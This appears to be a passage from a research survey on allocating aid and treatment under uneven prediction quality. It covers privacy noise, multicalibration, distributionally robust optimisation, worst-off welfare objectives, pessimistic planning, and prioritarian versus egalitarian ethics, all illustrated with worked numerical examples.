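*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) extends the model and finds that helping whole areas also has an advantage when individual welfare is hard to predict, because much of the unpredictability cancels out in an area's average. In a version where the planner can learn someone's welfare only by measuring it directly, helping whole areas is always better if measuring a person costs as much as helping them.

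The value of prediction also depends on what the planner wants to maximise. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash-transfer programme using a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them poor. It cost $13 per household to collect the information used to predict poverty, and each transfer was $100. Their typical programme had information on 20% of households and gave transfers to 5% of households. It gave households it had no information on an average score, so at this scale they would receive nothing.

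This programme already had about the right balance between surveys and transfers for reaching as many poor households as possible. But under a standard economic measure, in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption, collecting more data and making fewer transfers would raise total welfare. The planner would gain under this measure from distinguishing very poor households from moderately poor ones, which makes no difference to the number of poor households reached.

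More information about each person does not always help much. In a simulated German programme for people at risk of long-term unemployment, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that most of the benefit of prediction came from information about people's past dealings with the employment agency, while four other kinds of information added comparatively little. But recent immigrants would have little history with the agency, so the other kinds might matter more for them.

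### The cost of protecting privacy

Collecting data on a small group can expose its members. Even receiving anti-poverty aid can reveal that someone is poor, which may cause shame or make neighbours jealous. Differential privacy limits this exposure by adding random noise, so that each person's data has only a small effect on the published results.

When Jacobsen and Kohli apply this to aid for whole areas, they add privacy noise to the estimated share of well-off people in each area. The noise has a standard deviation inversely proportional to the number of people measured, because each person has more influence on the average of a small group. If it is 0.1 percentage points for an area with 10,000 people measured, it is ten points for an area with 100. Sampling error grows more slowly, from 0.5 to five points if about half of the people are well off, so privacy noise exceeds sampling error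 only in the smaller area.

Jacobsen and Kohli prove that protecting privacy has a negligible effect on total welfare in large populations if the programme helps a constant share of people. But noise added to protect privacy could still deprive a small area of its aid while barely affecting the total. Their method for targeting individuals avoids much of this problem when the planner already knows everyone's welfare. It adds noise mainly to the common cutoff for receiving aid, so the error does not depend on the size of a person's group.

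### Calibration within many groups

A planner can also correct some errors without collecting new kinds of information. Multicalibration, which the computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups, which may overlap. For every forecast value v, the average outcome among members of a group who receive that forecast must be close to v.

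Suppose a population has 450 majority men, 450 majority women, 50 minority men and 50 minority women, and a programme's average gain is as follows.

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.78 | 3.22 | 3 |
| Minority | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A forecast that everyone will gain three points is calibrated for men, women, the majority and the minority. But it is two points too low for minority men and two points too high for minority women. If the programme used up four points per person, an optimiser relying on this forecast would help nobody, even though minority men would gain five points each. Multicalibration would reveal the error if minority men were on the list of groups it checks.

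The usual method for correcting such errors works in steps:

1. Start with any set of forecasts.
2. Look for a group on the list whose members with a particular forecast have an average outcome that differs from it by more than the permitted margin.
3. Move those members' forecasts by the difference, d.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Correcting the forecast by d for a share s of the population lowers the average squared error by s × d². The correction for minority men, for example, lowers it by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The process must end because the average squared error cannot fall below zero. The final forecasts are right on average for every group on the list, so an optimiser that uses them will not systematically overestimate or underestimate the benefit to any of those groups.

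The guarantee is weaker for small groups because there are few outcomes to check. If a group of 100 people is spread evenly over ten forecast values, each value has only ten people. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, the observed rate at each value then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Some versions of multicalibration therefore cover only groups above a minimum size. Others limit the error multiplied by the group's share of the population, which allows larger errors for smaller groups. If that limit is 0.01, forecasts for a group that makes up 1% of the population could be off by as much as 1, the largest possible error for a probability. Multicalibration also cannot correct errors in the recorded outcomes.

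Multicalibration does not make forecasts equally informative for every group. In the treatment example, the shrunk forecasts are already calibrated for both groups, and for any smaller group that the clinic could define from its records, so multicalibration would leave them unchanged. But they account for 80% of the variation in true gains among the majority and only 20% among the minority, and the optimiser would still treat only 0.26% of the minority. Taking a second reading for every minority member would raise that share to about 1.5%.

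## What does optimising for the worst case protect, and whom can it hurt?

When better data cost too much or would not help, a planner can change what it optimises. Many proposals aim for the best result in a worst case rather than on average, and researchers describe most of them as "robust". The word covers at least three different objectives:

- Worst-group training fits a forecasting model so that its error is as low as possible for the group it predicts worst.
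- Worst-off-share welfare judges a policy by the average welfare of the people who end up worst off, such as the bottom tenth.
- Lower-bound planning replaces each group's forecast with a pessimistic one and picks the action with the highest total.

Training a model to do well on its worst-predicted group usually improves forecasts for that group. Optimising the welfare of the worst-off share of the population protects the group only if its members are badly off. Planning based on lower-bound estimates often takes help away from the group.

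### Changing the weights in training

In an earlier example, a model must give everyone the same forecast, although the true value is 0 for the 90% of people in the majority and 1 for the 10% in the minority. Average-loss training chooses 0.1, which suits the majority. A developer who uses distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the highest average loss that the model could have if the mix of people were somewhat different:

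DRO loss = maximum, over every distribution Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r, of the average loss under Q.

Here P is the observed distribution, D measures how far Q is from P, and the radius r is the largest distance allowed. Hashimoto and colleagues use the chi-squared distance, the average over the population of (new weight / old weight − 1)². The table shows what happens in the example as r grows.

| Radius | Highest possible weight on the minority | Forecast | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average squared error |
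|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DRO cuts the minority's error by more than two thirds but nearly triples the average error. This trade-off arises only because the model cannot distinguish the groups.

The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, because a large enough radius covers every group above a certain size. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if a minority makes up a share s of the population, its average loss is at most the DRO loss with radius (1/s − 1)². That radius is 81 for a 10% group and 16 for a 20% group.

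These radii are wider than necessary. A distribution that consists entirely of a 10% minority gives each member ten times their usual weight and everyone else none, so its chi-squared distance is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. For a 20% minority, the distance is 4. The extra width matters when losses vary within groups. With a radius of 9, Q can put at most 31% of its weight on the 1% of people with the highest losses. With a radius of 81, it can put 91% there, so the model may end up fitting a few people who have little in common except their high losses.

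Hashimoto and colleagues show that, instead of searching for the worst Q directly, the developer can choose a threshold, η, and minimise the average of (loss − η)², counting only people whose loss is above η. Each of these people gets weight in proportion to how far their loss exceeds η. If η is 0.2, a person with a loss of 0.8 gets six times the weight of a person with a loss of 0.3.

### Does it work on people?

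DRO kept the minority's accuracy at about 80% in the repeated simulation described earlier, where average-loss training usually ended up failing one of the two groups. In a further test, accuracy was still 75% for a minority that made up only 1% of users.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 online workers. They collected 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and trained systems on different mixes of the two, some to minimise average loss and others with DRO. Each worker used one system to copy ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the number of users would change over time.

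For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The workers were copying tweets that the researchers had assigned, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who write in the minority dialect themselves. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the error a developer minimises in training can differ from what users care about.

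### Training with known groups

If the developer knows everyone's group, a simpler method is available. Group DRO chooses the model that minimises

maximum, over all sets of weights λ, of (λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_G L_G),

where L₁ to L_G are the average losses of the G groups and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, the maximum always puts all the weight on one group, so the method minimises the loss of whichever group the model predicts worst. The paper applies it to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Average-loss training would weight these groups by how often doctors happened to order each combination.

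Group DRO can fail in large neural networks, which can memorise their training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how a network can learn a shortcut that works for most people and memorise the few for whom the shortcut fails. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, so optimising for the worst group barely changes the network, which still makes mistakes on new members of the minority.

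In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made it harder for networks to memorise their training examples by penalising large parameters heavily and stopping training early. One of their tests was Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions. Networks trained using group DRO with these precautions were much more accurate on the worst-predicted group in new images than networks trained to minimise average loss.

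Developers have since applied the method to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of up to about 13% in how often a model solves a problem within eight attempts. Its groups are difficulty levels of problems, so the result is little evidence about minorities. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) is more relevant. It uses group DRO to choose among system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, and reports better quality for the worst-served groups with almost no change in average quality. A robust objective can help the worst-off group with this little effect on the average when some options serve that group much better and everyone else about as well.

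### Noise, outliers and wrong labels

Worst-group training can hurt a minority if the majority is harder to predict. In the single-forecast example, suppose that the majority's outcomes vary around 0 with a variance of 1 that no model can explain. For a forecast m, the expected squared error is then m² + 1 for the majority and (1 − m)² for the minority. Average-loss training still produces a forecast of 0.1, which gives the minority an error of 0.81. Worst-group training produces a forecast of 0, because the majority now has the higher error at any forecast between 0 and 1, and its error is lowest at 0. This raises the minority's error to 1 but lowers the majority's only from 1.01 to 1.

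This could happen in practice, because men were both more numerous and harder to predict in the census data described earlier. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing each group's error with the lowest error achievable for that group, which in the example would bring the forecast back to 0.5. But that requires an estimate of each group's irreducible noise.

When the developer does not know the groups, a few bad records can do similar damage. Suppose data entry mistakes give 1% of people a value of −10, leaving 89% at 0 and a minority of 10% at 1. Average-loss training then gives a forecast of 0. A common version of DRO minimises the average loss of the worst-predicted tenth of people. The mistakes move its forecast from 0.5 to −0.1, which raises the minority's squared error to 1.21, compared with 1.00 under average-loss training.

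Statisticians usually give outliers less weight, whereas DRO gives them more. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist outliers. They also warn against using their method for loans, admissions or criminal justice, where the people with high losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

Knowing the groups helps only if the labels are right. Suppose 5% of 900 majority members and 20% of 100 minority members are mislabelled. The group labelled as the minority then has 125 people, and 45 of them, or 36%, belong to the majority.

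Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied wrong labels under a different kind of fairness rule. In one test, a model had to identify high earners about as often in each of three racial groups as in the whole population. They randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Models that met the rule for the labelled groups broke it for the true groups, and by more as the share of wrong labels rose.

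Wang and colleagues prove that if labelling errors leave a group's size unchanged and mislabel 20% of its members, the group's true detection rate can miss the target by at most 20 percentage points more than the labelled rate does. They also developed two methods that guard against wrong labels. One allows for any pattern of mislabelling up to a given amount. The other learns which mistakes are common from a small sample with both true and noisy labels. Both met the rule for the true groups on average at every level of noise, but made more errors overall. The second method generally made fewer errors than the first, so checking a small sample of labels can reduce the accuracy lost by guarding against wrong ones.

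### The average welfare of the worst-off share

Equal forecast errors do not guarantee good lives, so a planner might apply the worst case to welfare directly. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, propose choosing the policy that maximises

W_α = average welfare of the worst-off share α of people after the policy.

When α is 1, the measure is average welfare, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the welfare of the worst-off person. Fan and colleagues describe a diabetes drug that helps people at low risk but harms those at high risk. If most people are at low risk, a planner who maximises average welfare may prescribe the drug widely. A planner who uses a small α would give more weight to the people it harms.

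W_α is also the lowest average welfare of any subpopulation that contains at least a share α of the people, because no group of that size can do worse than the one made up of the worst-off people. A planner can therefore use W_α as a guarantee when applying a policy to a new population that will resemble some unknown part of the one studied. If W_0.1 is 6, every group that makes up at least a tenth of the studied population has an average welfare of at least 6, including minorities that nobody has identified.

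The guarantee covers people's level of welfare after the policy, not how much they lose. Suppose 900 majority members each have a welfare of 10 and 100 minority members each have 20. A policy that gives every majority member one point and takes six from every minority member raises W_0.1 from 10 to 11, so the planner adopts it. If the minority had also started at 10, W_0.1 would have fallen to 4 and the planner would have rejected the policy.

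Harm to some people within the worst-off share can also go unnoticed. Suppose the bottom quarter of 1,000 people is made up of 100 minority members and 150 poor majority members. If a policy takes 1.4 points from each minority member and gives one point to each poor majority member, and the same people stay in the bottom quarter, that quarter's total rises by ten points. W_0.25 therefore rises too, because it does not depend on how welfare is distributed below the cutoff.

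### What protecting the bottom quarter costs

Fan and colleagues tested their approach on data from a US experiment that randomly offered job training to about two thirds of 9,223 applicants. They looked for rules that offer training based on a person's education and previous earnings, and measured welfare by earnings over the following 30 months. The table shows the estimated results for four rules.

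| The rule maximises the average earnings of | Average earnings, bottom quarter | Average earnings, everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom 25% | $531 | $15,773 |
| The bottom 30% | $525 | $16,093 |
| The bottom 50% | $495 | $16,266 |
| Everyone | $453 | $16,673 |

Fan and colleagues point out that switching from the first rule to the last would cost the bottom quarter 14.6% of its earnings, while switching the other way would cost the whole population only 5.4%. They conclude that planners who want more equality should choose a small α. But the two percentages are of very different amounts. Compared with the last rule, the first gives people in the bottom quarter $78 more each and lowers average earnings in the other three quarters by about $1,230. Each dollar gained at the bottom therefore costs everyone else about $47 in total. A dollar is worth more to a poor person, but on these figures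 a planner would prefer the first rule only if they thought it was worth about 47 times as much.

The rule for the bottom 30% is a better compromise. Compared with the rule for the bottom 25%, it lowers the bottom quarter's average earnings by $6 and raises the overall average by $320. All of these estimates are uncertain, and those for the bottom quarter have standard errors of $41 to $48.

One way to limit the losses, which Fan and colleagues mention but leave for later work, is to allow only policies that leave every part of the earnings distribution at least as high as it would be without the policy. This would protect the top of the distribution but not every person, because two people could swap places, and one of them lose a great deal, without changing the distribution.

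A small α also makes welfare harder to estimate, because only a share α of the sample falls in the group whose welfare the planner is optimising. In simulations with 2,000 people, the estimated welfare of the bottom quarter under the chosen policy was on average $192 higher than the true figure of $1,119, an overestimate of 17%. The overestimate for the bottom 80% was about 2%, so the optimiser's curse was much stronger in relative terms when the planner focused on the bottom quarter. With 10,000 people, the overestimate for the bottom quarter fell to about 4%.

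### When forecasts hide the worst off

The objective's effect on a minority group depends on who is in the group. In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, Burgh and Melo (2026) used data on 3,010 American men to simulate a college subsidy for up to half of them. Maximising forecast average wages gave the subsidy to 83% of Black men and 40% of other men. Maximising forecast average wages for only the bottom quarter gave it to 99.9% of Black men and 35% of other men. Typical wages then fell by about 7% overall but rose by about 19% in the bottom quarter.

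Black men gained more in this simulation because, in these data, they had lower forecast wages without college and larger forecast gains from it, not because the planner was instructed to favour them. The sizes of the effects are doubtful, however. The main estimate implies that a degree roughly quadruples a man's wage. The researchers estimated the benefit of college by comparing men who grew up in counties with and without a four-year college, but growing up in a county with one had only a weak effect on who graduated.

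Burgh and Melo also estimated the gains with a simpler method, which does not account for unrecorded differences between people who choose college and those who do not. Its forecasts of wages without college were close to those of the main method (a correlation of 0.88), but its forecasts of the gains from college were almost uncorrelated with the main method's (0.003). For 26% of the men, the two methods led to different decisions about whether to subsidise them. A planner may therefore know who is badly off and still direct help to the wrong people, however much weight it gives to the worst off.

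Burgh and Melo applied their approach to data from the job-training experiment and found that focusing on the worst off did not change who got training, whereas Fan and colleagues had found large differences. The two papers estimate welfare in different ways, so the effect of a robust objective can depend on the estimation method as well as the population.

The method matters partly because forecasts can understate the harm to the people a policy hurts most. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2026) bounds the average change in welfare among these people and shows that it is always at least as bad as the figure a planner would get from average effects on people with the same recorded characteristics. In an earlier example, a treatment gives 50 minority members four points each and takes six from each of the other 50, so the forecast for all 100 is a loss of one point each. If the treatment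 doesn't affect the other 900 people, the worst-affected 5% of the population lose six points each, but the forecasts put their loss at one.

This gap is usually wider for a poorly predicted group. Suppose welfare has the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the weights on people's raw readings are 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, as in the treatment example. One in ten minority members is truly in the worst-off tenth of the population, but only about one in 140 has a shrunk forecast low enough to be placed in that tenth. A planner who uses the forecasts to find the worst off will miss nearly all the minority members among them.

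### Is robustness the same as caring about inequality?

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes a game based on John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. A planner designs a society, and an adversary then decides how likely the planner is to end up in each group. Different limits on the adversary lead the planner to maximise different measures of welfare, and the two readings of W_α are examples of this. The table applies four of these measures to three equally large groups with welfare of 2, 5 and 8.

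| What the adversary can do | What the planner maximises | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each group has a weight of one third | Average welfare | 5.0 |
| Assign the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the groups in any order | Gini welfare, which weights people by rank | 4.1 |
| Move 40% of the weight to any group | 60% of the average plus 40% of the minimum | 3.8 |
| Choose any weights | The minimum, or "maximin" | 2.0 |

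Cousins stresses that robustness and fairness are still different. Economists can derive the Gini measure from principles of fairness that involve no adversary or uncertainty. The distinction matters once data improve, because a planner that gives extra weight to the worst off only because it does not know the make-up of the population would have no reason to continue after a complete census, while a planner that objects to inequality still would.

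The game also assumes that the planner knows how well off each group is. The adversary can change the groups' weights, but this doesn't correct the error if a group with a score of 5 really has a welfare of 1. These measures therefore protect people from being neglected because they are few, but not from a bad forecast of their welfare.

Rawls's critics object most strongly to the last row of the table. A planner who maximises the minimum must reject a policy that would give 999 people ten points each but take a hundredth of a point from the worst-off person. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Rawls's approach was too risk-averse, and Harsanyi argued that maximin could not serve as a basis for morality. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that such criticisms also apply to their method. They also cite the objection that Rawls's theory concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual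 people or communities. This objection applies well to DRO, because the people with the highest losses can change each time the developer retrains the model.

The milder measures partly avoid this criticism. The policy would easily pass under the measure that gives 60% weight to the average and 40% to the minimum. But the planner must then justify the 40% weight, which can't be derived from the mathematics or the data.

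### Pessimistic forecasts

Lower-bound planning deals with uncertainty about the forecasts themselves. Suppose a programme has 50 places and must give them all to one of two groups. The forecast gain per person is 10 points for the minority, give or take 6, and 7 points for the majority, give or take 1. If both forecasts are right on average, giving the places to the minority will do more good. But the lower bound is 4 points for the minority and 6 for the majority, so a planner who maximises the lower bound of the total gain chooses the majority and gives up 3 points per place on average.

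The planner's caution causes this neglect. The planner acts like the employers in Aigner and Cain's model, who deduct something from a worker's predicted skill for uncertainty. Even a partial deduction can change the result, since deducting more than 60% of each margin puts the majority ahead. To regain the places under the full deduction, the minority would need a margin below 4, which would take at least 2.25 times as much data.

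Other ways of preparing for the worst case favour the minority. A planner might minimise its maximum regret, which is the most welfare it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. The minority's gain could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points per person and the majority's from 6 to 8. Choosing the minority could lose at most 4 points per person (8 − 4), while choosing the majority could lose as much as 10 (16 − 6), so the planner gives the places to the minority.

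Deducting a margin from each group's forecast separately can also exaggerate the risk to the total. If a policy affects ten equally large groups, and each forecast has a margin of 6 points, adding up the lower bounds takes 60 points off the combined forecast. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so a margin of about 19 points on the total would provide the same level of caution. Groups with little data suffer most from the larger deduction.

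Lower bounds are more useful when an action could harm a group. In the first section's table, action C gives one point to each of 900 majority members and takes 12 from each of 100 minority members, but the optimiser forecasts a loss of only two each and goes ahead. If it allowed for a ten-point error in its forecast for the minority, its pessimistic total would be 900 − 1,200 = −300, and it would do nothing. The protection depends on a realistic margin of error. A margin based only on sample size would miss the error if the survey was biased or nobody had measured the effect on the minority.

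The same caution also blocks good policies. The true effect on each minority member could have been a gain of eight points, with the same forecast and margin. The optimiser would still have done nothing, and the population would have missed a total gain of 1,700.

A planner who assumes the worst about how well off people are, instead of how much they would gain, can give a poorly predicted group more help. Suppose the minority's average welfare is forecast at 6, give or take 3, and the majority's at 5, give or take 0.5. A planner who helps the group with the lower forecast chooses the majority, but one who compares lower bounds chooses the minority, because its lower bound is 3 and the majority's is 4.5.

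## Does giving priority to the worse off make up for uneven forecasts?

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and would hold this even if every forecast were perfect. The extra weight depends on how badly off people are, so being hard to predict does not by itself increase it. One version of the view, however, favours people whose well-being is uncertain, because they might turn out to be very badly off. Under good conditions, this version gives a poorly predicted group the right weight on average, but it gives the planner no way to identify which members need help most.

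### Weights that fall as well-being rises

Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, write the prioritarian alternative to a plain sum of well-being as

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where the function g is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it rises with well-being but more and more slowly. Because g is increasing, the planner always prefers an outcome that is better for some people and worse for nobody. An extra point of well-being for a person at level u adds about g′(u), the slope of g at that level, so g′(u) is the person's weight.

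The usual choice of g is the Atkinson form,

g(u) = u^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln u if γ = 1,

which gives a person at level u the weight u^(−γ). The planner chooses γ, and a higher value means more priority. Compared with someone at level 40, a person at level 10 has twice the weight if γ is one half, four times if it is 1 and 16 times if it is 2. The form needs a scale of well-being with a meaningful zero. Adding 30 points to both levels would cut the first of those ratios from 2 to about 1.3.

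According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Equality versus Priority*, the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson independently proposed functions of this kind in 1969 and 1970, though they applied them to income. In philosophy, the view owes much of its influence to Derek Parfit. His *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) compares badly off people with mountaineers, who struggle to breathe because of their altitude and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Likewise, the weight given to a person's welfare depends only on how well off that person is. Egalitarians object to the gap between people, so they have to accept that if some people are partly blind, it would be in one way better if everyone became completely blind, whereas prioritarians see nothing good in that.

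A group's weight also does not depend on its size or the quality of its records. In the first section's table, action D gives one point to each of 900 majority members and takes five from each of 100 minority members, and every forecast is correct. Suppose g is the square root and majority members start at 10. Their gains add 139 to the prioritarian sum. The minority's losses subtract 93 if its members also start at 10, 145 if they start at 6, and 60 if they start at 20. Of these three cases, the planner rejects D only when the minority starts at 6.

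Giving priority to the worse off does not help with poor forecasts of who would benefit, either. In the clinic example, Dev has only a 3% chance of a place because the clinic measures his group badly. If all the patients are equally well off without treatment, priority gives him no extra weight, and his chance does not improve.

### Priority for prospects or for outcomes

A planner who is unsure how well off people are must decide where to apply g. Ex ante priority applies it to each person's expected well-being and maximises

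g(E[u₁]) + g(E[u₂]) + … + g(E[uₙ]),

where E[u] is the probability-weighted average of the levels a person might have. Ex post priority applies g to each possible level first and averages afterwards:

E[g(u₁)] + E[g(u₂)] + … + E[g(uₙ)].

In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, Voorhoeve writes that Adler recommends the ex post version of prioritarianism for large-scale public policy.

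Suppose the planner knows that A's well-being is 25, while B's is equally likely to be 9 or 41, so B's expected well-being is also 25. The planner can give a small, certain benefit to one of them. If g is the square root, the weight at level u is 1/(2√u), and the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Weight on a benefit to A | Weight on a benefit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected well-being | 1 | 1 |
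| Ex ante priority | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ex post priority | 0.1 | 0.1224 |

Only ex post priority favours B, by about 22%. B's weight is 0.167 if B is at 9 and 0.078 if B is at 41, which averages to about 0.122. This is higher than A's weight of 0.1 because 0.167 is further above 0.1 than 0.078 is below it.

This result depends on the shape of g′. The average weight E[g′(u)] is above g′(E[u]) for every uncertain level of well-being if g′ is strictly convex, which means that it falls steeply at low levels and flattens out at higher ones. (Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.) When the uncertainty is small,

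E[g′(u)] ≈ g′(m) + ½ × g‴(m) × variance,

where m is the person's expected well-being and g‴ is the third derivative of g, which is positive for the Atkinson form. The advantage grows quickly with γ. B's weight is 22% above A's if γ is one half, 69% above it if γ is 1 and about four times as large if γ is 2.

Some other functions give B no advantage. For levels below 50, g(u) = 100u − u² is increasing and concave, but its slope falls linearly. B's weight would be 82 at level 9 and 18 at level 41, which averages to 50, the same as A's. A function with the slope 2,500 − u² would give B 14% less weight than A. A planner can therefore give priority to the worse off ex post and still give less weight to people whose situation is uncertain.

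### What each version gives up

Ex post priority can require a planner to choose an option that is worse in expectation for everyone the choice affects. Otsuka and Voorhoeve illustrate this with Cathy, a healthy teenager with a 50% chance of developing a disability. Her parent must make a permanent choice now between a city with specialist treatment and a suburb where she would thrive if she stayed healthy.

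| | Cathy's well-being if healthy | If disabled | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The suburb is better for Cathy in expectation. The well-being scale already allows for sensible caution, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve define it by the risks that a calm, well-informed person would accept for Cathy's sake alone. But if g is the square root, ex post priority gives the city an average score of 7.00 and the suburb 6.92, so by that standard the parent should choose the city. Parfit credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with first pointing out this kind of conflict. The conflict arises because ex post priority drops Harsanyi's premise that social welfare depends only on people's expected utilities.

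Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that the parent could justify the suburb to Cathy however her health turned out, because it offered her the best prospects. They contrast her with two siblings, one healthy and one certain to become disabled, whose welfare in the city and the suburb matches Cathy's in her two possible futures. The parent could not justify the suburb in this way to the disabled sibling, who could never have benefited from it. Porter (2012) distinguishes the objection that prioritarians judge the single-person case wrongly from the objection that they fail to change their approach when several people's interests are at stake.

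Parfit replies that an option can be worse for Cathy in expectation and still have a one in two chance of being better for her, in exactly the case where she is badly off. When people decide for someone whose wishes they do not know, Parfit thinks they should avoid some risks that the person could reasonably have chosen to take. If the person can state a preference, those deciding should usually respect it, even if giving priority to the worse off would favour a different option.

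Ex ante priority avoids this conflict but has a different problem. Suppose that exactly one of two siblings, Frank and Gwyneth, will become disabled, and that each has a 50% chance. The levels are the same as in Cathy's table, so each child's expected well-being is 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, and ex ante priority favours the suburb. But one child is certain to end up at 70 and the other at 30 in the suburb, compared with 60 and 39 in the city. An ex ante prioritarian would prefer the city as soon as anyone learned which child would become disabled. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued that a planner should decide as it would with full information. A fully informed planner would choose the city whichever child became disabled, so on their view the planner should choose the city here too.

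Parfit proposed a hybrid that gives priority both to people with low expected well-being and to people who end up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider it better than either pure version but object that it treats Frank and Gwyneth the same as two siblings who will either both become disabled or both stay healthy. The second pair's interests never conflict, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve see less reason to choose the city for them. A prioritarian sum scores each person separately, so it cannot reflect whether people's fates are linked.

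Otsuka and Voorhoeve prefer a form of egalitarianism based on Fleurbaey's work. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the equal level of well-being that would be just as good. If one child at 70 and one at 30 in the suburb is as good as both at 45, and 60 and 39 in the city is as good as both at 47, the city is better for Frank and Gwyneth. There is no inequality in Cathy's case, so her parent compares 50 in the suburb with 49.5 in the city and chooses the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve add a separate concern for inequality in people's prospects, because an unequal outcome is less unfair if everyone had a chance of doing well.

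### People who already know how they are doing

A poorly measured person is usually already well off or badly off, unlike Cathy, whose future is not yet settled. This difference weakens the main objection to ex post priority. Suppose a planner knows that 50 of 100 minority members have a welfare level of 9 and the other 50 have a level of 41, but not which are which. The planner can fund either a food programme that would raise everyone at 9 by 5 points or a scholarship scheme that would raise everyone at 41 by 5.5. People sign up for what they need, so the planner doesn't have to identify them under either option.

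On the planner's evidence, each member's expected gain is 2.5 points from the food programme and 2.75 from the scholarships, so ex ante priority favours the scholarships. Ex post priority favours the food programme, which adds about 37 to the prioritarian sum, compared with 21 for the scholarships. An ex post prioritarian who chooses the food programme overrides everyone's "expected interest", but only as estimated from the planner's records. Half of the members would be better off with the food programme, and they probably know that they would.

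Parfit discusses a similar choice between helping whichever of two strangers is badly off and giving a slightly larger benefit to whichever is well off. He argues that not knowing which stranger is badly off makes no moral difference. This seems right for a planner with noisy data, since the badly off members of a group exist whether or not anyone can identify them.

An error that affects the whole group is harder to judge. If a survey may have been biased, all 100 members might be at 9 or all at 41, so their interests would not conflict. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection might seem to apply, because the members resemble the siblings who share the same fate, but Parfit points out that such people can still be worse off than everybody else. If most people are at 50 and two strangers may both be at 10, even an egalitarian has a reason to prefer the option that would help the strangers if they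 are at 10. This reply is strong for a minority group because there is always a majority to compare the group with.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The planner in these examples knew the odds, but for a group with hardly any records, the odds may be unknown. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2018) opens with a case of this kind. In 2009, the UK government had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, preparing for a new strain of H1N1 influenza. The money would have bought enough antiviral medicine and vaccine for the whole population.

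As Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, explains, Rowe and Voorhoeve want a planner to improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality in both prospects and final well-being. They also count unknown probabilities as a burden that lowers the value of a person's prospects. Suppose Ann and Bea will both go blind without treatment, which would leave them at 50, and a cure would put them at 80. The planner has two options:

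- Bea gets a treatment with a 50% chance of curing her, and Ann gets a new one whose chance of success nobody knows.
- Each of them gets a treatment whose chance of success is somewhere between 25% and 75%.

Rowe and Voorhoeve prefer the second option because it shares the uncertainty equally. A standard rule for decisions without known probabilities, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, illustrates this. It values a prospect at a weighted average of its lowest and highest possible expected values. If a cautious planner puts 60% of the weight on the lowest, the first option is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 to Ann and 65 to Bea. The second is worth 63.5 to each of them. The total is 127 either way, so the second option is better only because it is more equal.

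Of the theories in this section, this one comes closest to treating poor prediction as a disadvantage in itself. It gives a planner reason to insure Ann against a bad outcome, or to pay for research that would narrow the range of her chances. But the same caution can also count against her. Treating Bea would raise the value of her prospects from 50 to 65, while giving Ann the new treatment would raise hers from 50 to only 62. A planner who could treat only one of them would therefore choose Bea, as would a planner who compared lower bounds.

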